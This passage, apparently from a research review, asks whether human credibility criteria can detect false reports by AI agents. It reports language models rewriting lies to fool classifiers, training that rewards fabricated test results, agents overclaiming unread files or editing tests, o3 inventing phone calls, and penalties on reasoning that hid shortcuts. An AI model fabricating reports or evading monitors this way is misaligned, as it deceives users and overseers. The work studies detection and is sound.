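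These null results need the same caution as the one from 2004. A non-significant interaction doesn't show that liars failed to adjust, just as the 2004 result didn't show that coaching had left the gap unchanged. The 2020 article reports good statistical power, but its calculation used the size of the differences between truth tellers and liars, and an experiment large enough to detect those differences can still miss a change in them.

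One change in the 2020 study was hard to attribute to chance. Participants who had read about the cues gave fewer common knowledge details in their second account (0.43 on average, compared with 0.90). Leaving out a common knowledge detail, such as seeing the Mona Lisa, is much easier than inventing a complication, such as a missed train. Truth tellers and liars both gave fewer of these details, which is presumably why the change didn't show up as a successful countermeasure.

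### Why the reading helped so little

Many participants had not absorbed the text about the cues. In 2020 they rated their understanding of it at 4.09 out of 7 on average. When asked afterwards whether truth tellers report more complications than liars, 66.3% of those who had read the text answered correctly, compared with 47.0% of those who had not. The clearer text of 2022 raised the share of correct answers only slightly, to 71.7% in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Roughly a third of the participants who had read the text therefore either didn't know the most important cue or didn't believe in it. Disbelief is plausible because liars tend to think that complications sound suspicious.

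The task may also have been too hard. The interpreters were supposed to make it easier, but they translated only after the participant had finished answering a question, so the extra time came too late to improve that answer. Another problem is that participants received the text after they had finished preparing, so liars who learned from it that convincing accounts contain complications had to go back and work some into a story they already had.

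The coaching in the blackboard experiment was better in almost every respect than the later texts. The experimenter told participants what to do, gave examples that fitted their story, made them rehearse it and prompted them for whatever was missing. The later texts described how truth tellers and liars differ but, except for the summary sentence added in 2022, left readers to work out how to use this. The researchers did this deliberately, to test whether liars could benefit from reading published articles. The two sets of experiments don't contradict each other, because a few minutes of personal training can raise a liar's score where reading an academic text for as long may not.

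Complications may also be hard to fake, as the cognitive explanation of CBCA would predict. How raters score them matters. In the blackboard experiment, one dropped game piece earned the full point for unexpected complications. In the first experiment of 2022, raters counted every complication, and uninformed truth tellers had more than six. Even if a liar can easily invent one complication, inventing six that fit together is harder.

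None of the experiments separates these explanations. A direct test would give liars the blackboard training, with examples and rehearsal, and then count their complications. Until someone runs that test, the failures of 2020 and 2022 are weak evidence that the cue itself is hard to fake.

### Which criteria are easy to imitate?

The easiest criteria to fake are probably those that liars avoid only to protect their image, such as admitting memory gaps and making corrections, because they require no knowledge of the event. A quoted sentence, a feeling or a single mishap takes some invention, but the blackboard training shows how little help a liar needs, since the experimenter only had to ask what the visitor might have said. These criteria are especially easy to satisfy when a rater records only whether they are present.

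Criteria that depend on the whole account should be harder to fake. A liar has to keep a long series of complications consistent and pay constant attention to keep their own reasoning out of the story. Plausibility may also be hard to fake. Raters in the 2022 experiments judged it on a scale from 1 to 7, and it separated truth tellers from liars by 1.09 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.62 in the second, more than any of the counted cues did. Reading about the other cues did not significantly improve liars' plausibility ratings. However, the texts they read did not mention plausibility, and it is hard to say how a liar would follow advice to be plausible.

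Matching an account to outside evidence is harder still, because a liar can't produce a receipt for a trip that never happened. Yet liars in the second experiment of 2022 mentioned more checkable sources, such as photos and booking emails, after reading about the cues (2.08 on average, compared with 1.36), even though the text hadn't mentioned such sources. Vrij, Leal and colleagues think the liars felt they had to do something to seem credible and chose badly, since an investigator could ask to see the photos. The result may also be due to chance, as it was the only significant difference among the six measures they compared.

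This ranking relies more on reasoning than on measurement. The 2004 article gives only total scores for the coached groups, so it doesn't show which of the eight taught criteria the liars added. Raters also agreed poorly on two of the criteria, spontaneous corrections and unexpected complications, with a correlation of 0.35 for each. If liars added convincing corrections, the raters may not have recorded them reliably.

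Aldert Vrij is also an author of every experiment described here, so independent replication would be valuable. The participants were mostly students, with some schoolchildren, who told low-stakes lies about a wiped blackboard or a holiday. Real liars may have more to lose and weeks to prepare, and they can get feedback on a draft or have a language model rewrite it. The successes of 2000 to 2006 therefore show roughly the minimum that coaching can achieve, and the failures of 2020 and 2022 provide little evidence about what a determined liar could do with more practice.

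## Can language models make false accounts pass, and does training coach them?

A liar who struggles to invent convincing details can ask a language model to supply them. In two experiments, language models rewrote stories that people had made up, and human judges or lie-detection software classified many of the new versions as truthful. Agents write their own reports, so nobody has to request a rewrite. Developers train agents by rewarding attempts that a grader scores highly, so a grader who sees little besides the report may in effect coach the agent to write convincing reports.

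### Rewriting invented stories

Both experiments used Hippocorpus, a collection of short autobiographical stories. Some writers described a memorable event from the past six months and summarised it in two or three sentences. Others received only a summary and made up a story to fit it.

Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, had OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo, and later GPT-4o, rewrite 262 of the invented stories to make them seem true. They left 243 true stories unchanged. Online participants then rated stories from 0 to 10, either for truthfulness or only for detail. The detail rating resembles CBCA's criterion of quantity of details, so it is the closest either experiment comes to testing the credibility criteria.

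Participants who rated the truthfulness of the original stories couldn't tell true ones from false ones. Ratings of detail worked slightly better. True stories scored 0.30 standard deviations higher, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 56%. In their second study, Kleinberg and colleagues aimed the rewrites either at people rating detail or at a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases. In each case, they gave the language model some information about how its target decides.

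| Invented stories | People rating detail, true minus invented (d) | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original (first study) | 0.30 | 64% |
| Rewritten to convince people | −0.04 | 63% |
| Rewritten to convince the classifier | 0.36 | 51% |

Each set of rewrites defeated its intended target and left the other about as accurate as before. Unlike in the blackboard experiment, the interaction was statistically significant for the human judges, which is direct evidence that the target mattered. Length alone doesn't explain the result, because participants rated the stories rewritten for people as being as detailed as the true ones, even though the rewrites averaged 242 words and the true stories 360.

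However, the human judges were not very accurate to begin with. Earlier research found a gap of 0.97 on the same rating, and nobody has shown that rewriting would close a gap of that size. The judges were also untrained, and each story's score averaged only about three ratings.

### People against a language model

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which online participants and Meta's Llama 3.3 each tried to reverse the verdict of a classifier trained on Hippocorpus. Some had to make an invented story pass as true, and others had to make a true story pass as invented. They had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's verdict and confidence after each one. Each rewrite had to keep the meaning of the original and stay within 20 words of its length.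 The researchers excluded inattentive participants, texts that were too short and rewrites that strayed from the original, which left 223 sequences of attempts by people and 278 by the model.

| | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that passed as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Truths that passed as lies | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Attempts needed for the best version of a lie | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Classifier's AUROC afterwards | 0.59 | 0.77 |

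The model got far more lies past the classifier than people did (first row), but it lowered the AUROC less (last row). One reason is that the AUROC also covers true stories made to look false, and people managed this with half of them. Another is that the model's lies mostly crossed the classifier's cut-off but still tended to look less true than the true stories did. A stricter cut-off would catch some of these lies, but it would also flag more honest accounts. For catching liars, the first row is mainly the relevant one, because honest people rarely try to sound deceptive.

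The 90.6% is probably higher than it would be for an ordinary set of lies. Pfründer and colleagues used only stories that the classifier had judged correctly with at least 80% confidence, so it made no errors on this set before any rewriting. Some of its confidence was probably luck that any rewording would undo. To check this, the researchers asked Llama 3.3 to paraphrase the stories, without mentioning deception. One paraphrase made 35.4% of the lies pass as true, compared with 53.8% for the model's first deliberate attempt to deceive. Trying to deceive therefore helped, but much of the model's success came from rewording alone. Luck in the selection of stories would not explain why paraphrasing made only 0.8% of the true stories pass as lies.

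Pfründer and colleagues conclude that language models "default to the truth", adding generic signs of truth whatever the goal. One of their measures, a rough version of Reality Monitoring, subtracts a score for words about thinking from a score for words about perception. When people wanted a lie to seem true, they raised this score by 0.81, and when they wanted a truth to seem false, they lowered it by 2.96. The model raised it in both cases, by 2.26 for lies and 2.57 for truths. The researchers suggest that because models are trained to be helpful and honest, they treat deception as a matter of false facts and don't learn how liars sound.

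The data fit that reading but don't establish it. In the first attempt to make truths sound false, the model's instructions made no difference compared with plain paraphrasing. The model may have used the wrong cues, as the researchers think, or it may not have really tried. They fully tested only one attacking model against one classifier, and that model is much weaker than the agents of late 2026. Llama's normal style may also happen to resemble the true stories in this collection.

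The model's inability to imitate a liar matters little for detecting false reports, because an agent with something to hide needs to sound truthful. More importantly, neither experiment had trained raters score the rewrites with CBCA, and neither retrained its classifier on rewritten lies, which might have restored some of its accuracy. Software could tell original stories from rewritten ones with about 80% accuracy. That might help an investigator spot an edited witness statement, although honest people use language models too. It wouldn't help with agents, because a language model writes all their reports, true and false.

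### How training could act as coaching

In the blackboard experiment, an experimenter told the liars what a convincing account contains. Agents learn without such explanations, through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. The grader can be a person, another language model or an ordinary program.

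Suppose the payment agent is still in training and often skips the tests. Sometimes it reports that 212 tests passed, and sometimes it admits that it ran none. A grader who reads only the report will probably prefer the first version, so training will lead the agent to invent test runs more often. This can happen without the grader intending it or knowing which features make a report seem convincing.

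A little arithmetic shows when inventing the test run pays. Say that a false claim earns 1 if the grader believes it and −c if the grader catches it, which happens with probability p. Admitting that the tests did not run earns a. The false claim earns more on average when (1 − p) − pc is greater than a, which means

p < (1 − a) / (1 + c).

If an admission earns nothing (a = 0) and a detected lie goes unpunished (c = 0), lying scores better on average than admitting unless the grader catches every lie. If an admission earns half marks and a detected lie loses a full mark, lying scores better only when the grader catches fewer than one lie in four. These values are invented, but they show that developers can discourage false claims by checking more often, punishing detected lies or rewarding admissions.

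Smyth and colleagues also point out that training often gives one score to a whole attempt, so a false sentence in otherwise good work can earn the same reward as the rest.

### Evidence that training rewards appearances

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributes o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the company acknowledged that its models "may learn to lie about successfully completing a task", in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *The End of Bullshit AI*. OpenAI knows how it trained o3, so its explanation carries weight, but it was made after the fact. It would be stronger if OpenAI had changed only the graders and shown that the false claims became rarer.

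Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran an experiment closer to that. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards meant to stand in for human approval. For the answers, the reward came from software trained on human judgements. For the programs, it depended on passing only the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program.

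| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval, percentage points | Wrong answers that people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, users' preferences between chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models barely became more accurate. The evaluators kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's. Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing. In one example, it supported a wrong answer with fabricated quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

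In a comparison experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct. These models improved at the task and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the problem came from rewarding something other than correctness, rather than from reinforcement learning itself. However, the models were small and are now old, and they wrote answers and programs, not accounts of their own actions.

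Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's honesty depends on what it believes graders want. They took versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

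The version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second task, which gave the models an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator, produced a similar pattern.

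The 87% was close to how often the late version had broken its promise before reading any of the documents, so it behaved as if it already expected graders to reward completion. OpenAI has also found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task is graded as capabilities training continued. Højmark and colleagues ran these honesty tests only on unreleased versions of o3, and breaking a promise differs from reporting work that never happened. But the experiment is the best evidence that a model can learn what its grader rewards and change its honesty to match.

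### Penalising what a model writes

To encourage honest reports, a developer could run a text-based detector during training and lower the score of any report it flags. But the model might learn to avoid the wording that triggers the detector and still report work it never did.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Afterwards, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts taken silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and that in a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

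The effect can also spread from one kind of text to another. In small experiments in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, penalising a model for mentioning a form of cheating in its output also removed the mention from its reasoning. A credibility checklist used as a training penalty could fail in the same way. Flagged reports would become rarer whether or not false ones did, and the developer could no longer use the checklist as an independent test.

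### What remains untested

None of these studies trained an agent against CBCA or scored its reports for the criteria afterwards. It is also hard to predict whether ordinary training raises an agent's score, because a grader who wants finished work might reward precise figures and plenty of detail but mark down corrections and admitted gaps. The agent would then learn to meet some criteria and avoid others.

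A detector needs true and false reports to score differently, though, even if both score high. A grader who can't tell them apart rewards the same words equally in both, so training doesn't push the agent to write them differently. That is a reason to expect false reports to resemble true ones, but it doesn't show that they do. A direct test would train two copies of an agent on the same tasks, with one grader seeing only the reports and the other also seeing the execution records. Raters could then compare how well the criteria separate true from false reports in each copy.

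Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training causes overclaiming, and they offer another explanation that requires no mistakes by graders. The training tasks may have been easy enough that the model always did the work it reported, so it never learned to withhold claims of completion when the work was unfinished. It would then overclaim only when given long and tedious jobs. On this account, training would not have coached the agent to deceive, but readers might be no better off, since the agent would describe an unfinished review in the words it had learned to use for finished ones.

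Training can also push towards honesty. The late version of o3 that broke 87% of its promises broke only 9% when it had learned that honesty would earn the reward. OpenAI's remedy after o3, rewarding admissions of failure, relies on the same principle. Smyth and colleagues found that the later GPT-5.6 models still overclaimed often, but they did not test o3 for comparison, so the remedy may have reduced the problem without solving it.

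OpenAI has also trained a version of GPT-5 to confess misbehaviour. As *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* explains, the model first answers as usual, then responds to a separate prompt, where it earns reward for admitting any misbehaviour. This encourages honesty in the confession, which a user who reads only the original report would not see.

Rewarding admissions can also fail if the grader can't check them. On a task known to be impossible, admitting failure is correct. On an ordinary task, an agent could be rewarded for a harmless admission, such as not having tested an old browser, while still inventing the 212 tests. The admission would also count as a sign of truth under CBCA.

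## Does the reasoning behind the criteria apply to an agent's report?

Nobody seems to have tested whether the criteria work on agents' reports. Searches of recent preprints turn up no study that scored such reports using CBCA or Reality Monitoring, although a psychology journal may have published one. In the closest work, Pfründer and colleagues applied their rough Reality Monitoring measure to human stories that a model had rewritten. For now, the case for using the criteria on agents depends on argument, and any list of signs to look for in their reports is conjecture.

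For people, the argument has three premises. A truthful witness has a memory of the event that a liar lacks. Inventing a convincing account without that memory takes effort. Liars also want to look honest, so they leave out details they think would raise doubts.

### Is there a memory to draw on?

The tool output in an agent's context is the closest thing it has to an experience. If the payment agent had run the tests, its context would have contained the number of tests, the time they took and perhaps a warning. It ran nothing, so it had no such text. The premise holds to that extent, because an honest report and a false one start from different material. An honest agent even has an advantage over a witness, because it can copy its material word for word.

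But an agent that skips work usually has plenty of real material too. In one security audit, Claude Fable 5 said it had read the full source of the billing service, "roughly 2,300 lines across ~100 files", and listed the parts by name. Smyth and colleagues found that it had opened 41 of the 100 files. The total was accurate, as the service has 2,253 lines, but an agent can get that figure from a single command that counts lines, and the names from a directory listing. These details are like the school building in Köhnken's example, which a child could describe whether or not the accusation was true. A careful rater would disregard them, but would have to know what the agent saw to identify them.

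An agent may also lose track of where its material came from. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a human memory experiment for six open-weight models. The models received some word pairs complete and made up the second word of others. When the researchers asked about each pair straight away, every model recognised all of its own words. When they asked after a block of 10 or 20 pairs, without giving feedback, the models correctly identified 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own. Most models could barely tell the two sources apart and leaned towards answering "supplied", though Llama 3.3 did much better. An agent would make the same mistake if it guessed a test count and later took the guess for a result.

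These models are much weaker than current agents, and word pairs are not tool output. Ranjan and colleagues also left the context length at the software's default, so the earliest pairs may have dropped out of some sessions. An agent with its full log in view can probably do better. On long jobs, though, an agent may have to work from a compressed memory of its earlier steps. Tekofsky reports that when o3 got stuck opening a Twitter account, it made up a placeholder name and password. She suspected that these details would stay in its memory after the note that they were invented had gone. She compared the agents in the AI Village and found that only o3 often invented placeholders and then forgot they were fake.

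A model's words may not reflect where its material came from, even if its internal state does. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on Wikipedia passages assumed to be either in their training data or too recent to be. A classifier using the models' internal activations separated the two sets with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.95, and adding features of the output made almost no difference. This is weak evidence about agents. The "recent" passages date from after January 2018, so models released in 2024 may well have trained on them, and the classifier may have detected the passages' age instead. The signal also collapsed on another benchmark.

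### Does invention take effort?

For an agent, this premise mostly fails. A human liar has to think of details that fit and then remember them. A language model has learned from many test logs, and inventing a count takes it no more work than reporting a real one. Its earlier statements usually stay in its context, which helps it stay consistent.

Köhnken's contrast between a remembered episode and a general script may still be useful. The models that approved Smyth and colleagues' defective proof had corrected its faulty step without saying so, so their reports described "the expected document rather than the supplied one". If agents generally invent what they expect, their false reports should contain few surprises. For example, an agent that made up a test run would rarely mention a test that failed for an unrelated reason.

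Looking for surprises in a report, such as a timeout or a missing package, is the most promising idea from the human theory, but it has two weaknesses. Many honest test runs are uneventful, so a lack of surprises is weak evidence that the agent did no work. And a model that has learned to sound convincing could invent a surprise as easily as it invents a pass count.

An agent has to do more work to get the details right than to make them up. It can write that the tests took 48.3 seconds without running them, but it would have to run them to find out how long they really take. A rater who has only the report's text can't tell whether the figure is wrong.

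The false part of a report may also be very small. For *When lies are mostly truthful*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) collected 2,088 statements from people and recorded which parts were lies. A typical deceptive statement was two-thirds true, and the liars took most of the invented third from their own past experiences. A language model trained for the task distinguished these statements from fully truthful ones with 64% accuracy. The payment agent's message could be harder to classify, since it might contain a single false clause about the tests in a long and accurate description of the fix.

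### Does an agent try to look honest?

It is unknown whether agents hide gaps and mistakes to make a good impression, as human liars do. Training can discourage or reward admitting them, and an agent that was rewarded may have learned that admissions make a good impression. If so, it would resemble a human liar who has read about CBCA and admits gaps to seem truthful.

Agents sometimes admit things that a person with something to hide would keep quiet. In the pilot study for *Truthgate* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-4B had to fix code when one of the tests contradicted the others. In nine of the 12 runs with the first version of the prompt, it edited the contradictory test, declared the task done and disclosed the edit. A CBCA rater could count the disclosure as self-deprecation. However, the prompt did not forbid editing tests, so the model may have had nothing to hide.

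The next version of the prompt forbade such edits and told the agent to say so if the tests could not all pass. An instruction like this weakens an admission as evidence, just as an interviewer's leading question does. A reader who sees only the report can't tell whether the agent admitted the gap unprompted or because it was told to.

### Lying or improvising?

Some false claims may have no motive. Mowshowitz's *o3 Is a Lying Liar* (2025) collects examples from users of o3. One user wanted somewhere to get oatmeal, and o3 claimed to have made several phone calls in eight seconds to confirm details about a café. Another asked for the sources behind an estimate about scholarships, and o3 cited private chats and in-person question sessions.

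One commenter on the post argued that some of these claims are improvisation. For example, o3's claim that it spent a weekend reading a document is too obviously false to convince anyone, and it is pointless because users would prefer a quick answer. But a person given the same task might say it truthfully. On this view, the model is playing a human-like character and filling in the details that such a character would give. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* mentions a similar case, in which Claude promised to bring employees their snacks while wearing "a navy blue blazer and a red tie". Anthropic compares language models to actors or authors who can simulate many characters, including the assistant.

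The commenter conceded that the argument is weaker for claims that could benefit o3 if anyone believed them, such as owning a laptop or making phone calls. Another commenter replied that the whole pattern, including the weekends, is what one would expect from a model that had learned to exploit its graders. One user in Mowshowitz's collection reported that o3 wrote in its visible reasoning on a hard puzzle that it should fabricate an answer to satisfy the user. The experiment in which a late version of o3 changed its honesty to suit its grader also suggests that the fabrication is strategic. Improvisation explains useless details like the weekend well, but it is a poorer explanation for invented test results, which make unfinished work look finished.

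The two explanations have different implications for the motivational criteria. An improvising agent isn't managing an impression, so it has no reason to leave out slips and gaps. It might even invent some, because people make copying errors and forget things. A strategic agent has a reason to leave them out only if it has learned that graders dislike them.

Improvised details can also make the other criteria give the wrong result. A CBCA rater could credit the weekend of reading as contextual embedding, since it links the work to daily routine. But when an agent reports it, the same detail shows that the statement is false. Such human details would be an excellent sign of invention if agents produced them often, but developers can easily notice them and train agents to avoid them.

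### Possible signs in an agent's report

The table pairs some of the criteria with signs that might appear in an honest report. The entries are judgements that nobody has tested.

| Criterion | Possible sign in an honest report | How cheaply an agent could invent it | Effect of style rules and short summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of details | Exact commands, file names, counts and times | Almost free | A length limit removes most of them |
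| Reproduction of conversation | Quoted output or error messages | Cheap, since error messages follow standard patterns | Quotations rarely survive in a short summary |
| Unexpected complications | Failed commands, missing packages, a test that fails at first | One is cheap, but several that fit the code are harder | An agent told to report only the outcome leaves them out |
| Admitting lack of memory | Files not read, tests not run | Almost free if the gap is harmless | A request for limitations produces them, and a fixed answer format can rule them out |
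| Spontaneous corrections | A revised diagnosis or a withdrawn claim | Almost free | They vanish if the agent writes up only its final view |
| Superfluous details | A warning that has nothing to do with the task | Cheap | Instructions to be concise remove them |

The corrections criterion applies especially poorly to agents' reports. CBCA raters work from transcripts of speech, where a witness has to correct a mistake aloud. An agent usually writes its final report after the work is over, so if it changed its mind along the way, it can just give the final answer.

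The criterion that credits admitted gaps applies better to an agent's report, though for a different reason. A witness's "I can't remember" is useful mainly as a sign of honesty, whereas an agent that discloses a gap also tells the user what work remains. In a release check, Claude Opus 5 said it had read about 100 files in full and had only searched the remaining 120 or so for particular problems. It had left 54 files unopened, all in the groups it said it had covered by searching. A developer can act on the agent's disclosure without judging its honesty.

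The Reality Monitoring criterion of cognitive operations seems unsuitable for agents' reports because it counts reasoning as a sign of invention. Developers want to know why a bug occurred and why the fix works, so a good honest report contains many inferences.

Style affects almost every row of the table, so comparing a terse agent with a talkative one would be unwise. A fairer comparison would use reports from the same model working under the same instructions. This is easier with agents than with witnesses, because a developer can run an agent hundreds of times on jobs where the log records what it did. Those runs could supply the norms that CBCA lacks for individual speakers. The norms might not last, though, since a new model or a changed prompt could alter the style.

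### Scoring two reports

Suppose that one version of the payment agent runs the tests and writes a short message. Another runs nothing and writes a long one.

> **Honest:** Fixed the double charge. All 212 tests pass.

> **False:** I said earlier that the fault was in the webhook, but it was in the retry handler, which sent the charge again after a timeout without checking whether the first one had gone through. I added the check. The first test run failed with "expected 1 charge, got 2", because I had carelessly put the check after the retry. I moved it, and all 212 tests then passed in 48.3 seconds, with one deprecation warning from the date library. I couldn't test against the live payment gateway.

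A rater using the same scale as for Anna and Ben might give these scores, again leaving out criteria that neither report meets.

| Criterion | Honest | False | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical structure | 2 | 2 | Both reports make sense |
| Quantity of details | 1 | 2 | The honest report gives only a test count |
| Descriptions of interactions | 0 | 2 | Edit, failure, second edit, pass |
| Reproduction of conversation | 0 | 1 | The error message |
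| Unexpected complications | 0 | 1 | The failed first run |
| Superfluous details | 0 | 1 | The deprecation warning |
| Spontaneous corrections | 0 | 1 | The webhook |
| Admitting lack of memory | 0 | 1 | The live gateway |
| Self-deprecation | 0 | 1 | "Carelessly" |
| Total | 3 | 12 | |

The false report scores four times as high as the honest one. Restricting the scoring to passages a liar would have to invent doesn't help much. The rater would drop the remarks about the webhook and the gateway, which may well be true, but the false report would still score 10.

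The example deliberately exaggerates the problem, just as the one with Anna and Ben exaggerated the gap in the other direction. An agent could equally well write a short false report or a detailed honest one. But the agent could have written everything in the long message without running a test, and a two-line message is normal from an agent told to be brief.

Something similar happened in the security audit. GPT-5.6-luna read every line of the billing service and found all four planted defects. Its description of the review listed the areas covered but gave no file or line counts. Fable 5, which had skipped 59 files and missed all four defects, gave both counts. A rater judging only by numerical detail would have preferred the false account. Smyth and colleagues picked these runs as illustrations, so the runs don't show how often this happens.

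### Omissions

If an agent doesn't mention the tests, a rater has nothing to score. The criteria describe what an account contains, and only one of them, the admission of gaps, has much to do with what is missing. But the lack of an admission proves little, because an agent that did all the work has no gaps to admit.

Reports of complete and incomplete reviews can be worded very similarly. In the same security audit, GPT-5.6-terra described a review "covering every registered HTTP route", followed by a list of other areas, and didn't mention 25 files that it had never opened. GPT-5.6-luna's description of its complete review had the same form. It added that some material outside the folder was unavailable, so the admission criterion would have correctly favoured luna's report here. But that material was unrelated to the files the agent was supposed to review, and terra could truthfully have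 added the same sentence.

Vague verbs may be a better clue. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had "evaluated" 210 backlog items when it had opened 24 of the 519 files, and that it had "cross-checked" 240 proofs when it had opened 21. An agent can use either verb without claiming to have read anything in full. Honest agents use such verbs too, and CBCA has no criterion for them.

### Claims inherited from other agents

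If a subagent invents the 212 passing tests and the main agent repeats the figure, the main agent has a real source in its context, the subagent's message, and can quote it word for word. It is like a child who sincerely repeats what a parent suggested, and the theory behind CBCA doesn't cover that case.

Tekofsky describes how agents can exaggerate such a claim as they repeat it. Agents in the AI Village built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and they emailed charities about it. Only Heifer International replied, sending separate rejections to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, which it called "social proof". Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote to other organisations that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer was "deploying globally". Opus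 4.1's memory notes contained both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim. Because the story became more specific with each retelling, a rater who rewards detail would have trusted the later emails more.

Delegation also seems to shift misleading reports towards omission. When Smyth and colleagues required subagents, explicit overclaims fell from 207 to 98 of 600 runs, but omissions rose from 69 to 85. This may be because the main agent lacks information about which files its subagents skipped, so it can't disclose those gaps. Its omissions would then reflect missing information more than any wish to look good.

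A main agent can at least say which work it delegated. In one complete infrastructure review, Fable 5 named the parts it had read itself and the parts it had given to a subagent, and said it had verified the subagent's main findings. This shows where each claim came from, which is more useful to a reader than extra detail about the files. But an agent could make up such a statement as easily as a test count, and a reader would need both agents' logs to confirm it.

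## Can the wording of an agent's report reveal that it is false?

Wording can reveal a false report to some extent, in the kind of setting the detection software was trained on. Advani trained simple word-counting software on customer-service conversations, and it separated false claims of success from true ones with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. In a different line of business, the figure fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Language models that judged the same kind of conversations reached 0.64 at best. However, some of the software's success may have little to do with how agents word a false report.

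### Two collections of runs

Advani took 9,876 conversations from tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a retailer or a telecoms company. The agents came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and could look up and change records in a database. At the end of each conversation, a program compared the database with the state the task required. By that test, 8,146 conversations succeeded and 1,730 failed.

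To find the failures in which the agent had claimed success, Advani searched the last message of each failed conversation for two lists of phrases. One list contained signs of completion, such as "successfully", "has been", "you're all set" and a refund followed by a sum of money. The other contained signs of failure or unfinished work, such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry", "shall I proceed" and a transfer to a human. Advani labeled the 616 messages that matched only the first list as false successes and the 753 that matched only the second as honest failures, and set aside the 361 that matched both or neither. Of 200 labels checked by hand, 91.5% were judged correct.

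Of all the conversations, 6.2% ended in a false success. False successes made up 45% of failures for the airline and 47% for the retailer, but only 3% for the telecoms company, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. By model, their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. Its reasoning tended to consist of arguments that the requested action should have worked, with no check of the database.

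The second collection comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in email, payment, shopping and music apps. The agents call the apps' interfaces and finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, without a closing message. Advani kept 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had filled in that field. The agent had written "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%), which made them false successes, and "fail" in the other 454. The 75.8% excludes runs that stopped without a status and two agent designs that never wrote "fail". The agents ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

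### How software can judge a message by counting words

The simplest of Advani's detectors rests on a weighting scheme called TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. The software lists every word and every pair of adjacent words in the training messages. For each message, it then gives each phrase a weight that is high if the phrase is frequent in that message and rare elsewhere. One common version is

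weight = (1 + ln(count in this message)) × ln(all messages / messages containing the phrase).

In a collection of 1,000 messages, a word that occurs in all of them gets a weight of ln 1, which is zero. A phrase that occurs once in this message and in ten messages overall gets a weight of ln 100, or about 4.6.

Logistic regression then uses labelled examples to fit a coefficient for each phrase. Phrases more common in false successes tend to get positive coefficients, and those more common in true successes tend to get negative ones. To score a new message, the software multiplies each phrase's weight by its coefficient and adds up the results. Advani also fed the same weights to 300 small decision trees, and trained a neural network with 184 million parameters that processes the words in order.

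This scoring uses only the wording of a message and doesn't involve looking for the refund. Two identical messages get identical scores, so the payment agent's "212 tests passed" would score the same whether or not the tests had run. A detector of this kind can work only if false reports tend to contain different words from true ones.

### How far the results carry

The detectors had to separate the 616 false successes from the 8,146 true ones. Advani tested the detectors on conversations held back from training, and varied how closely these resembled the training conversations.

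| Test conversations | Word weights, logistic regression | Word weights, decision trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| From an unseen model family | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| About unseen tasks | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| From the other business (airline or retailer) | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The neural network did no better than the word counts, so whatever distinguishes the two groups is mostly visible in short phrases.

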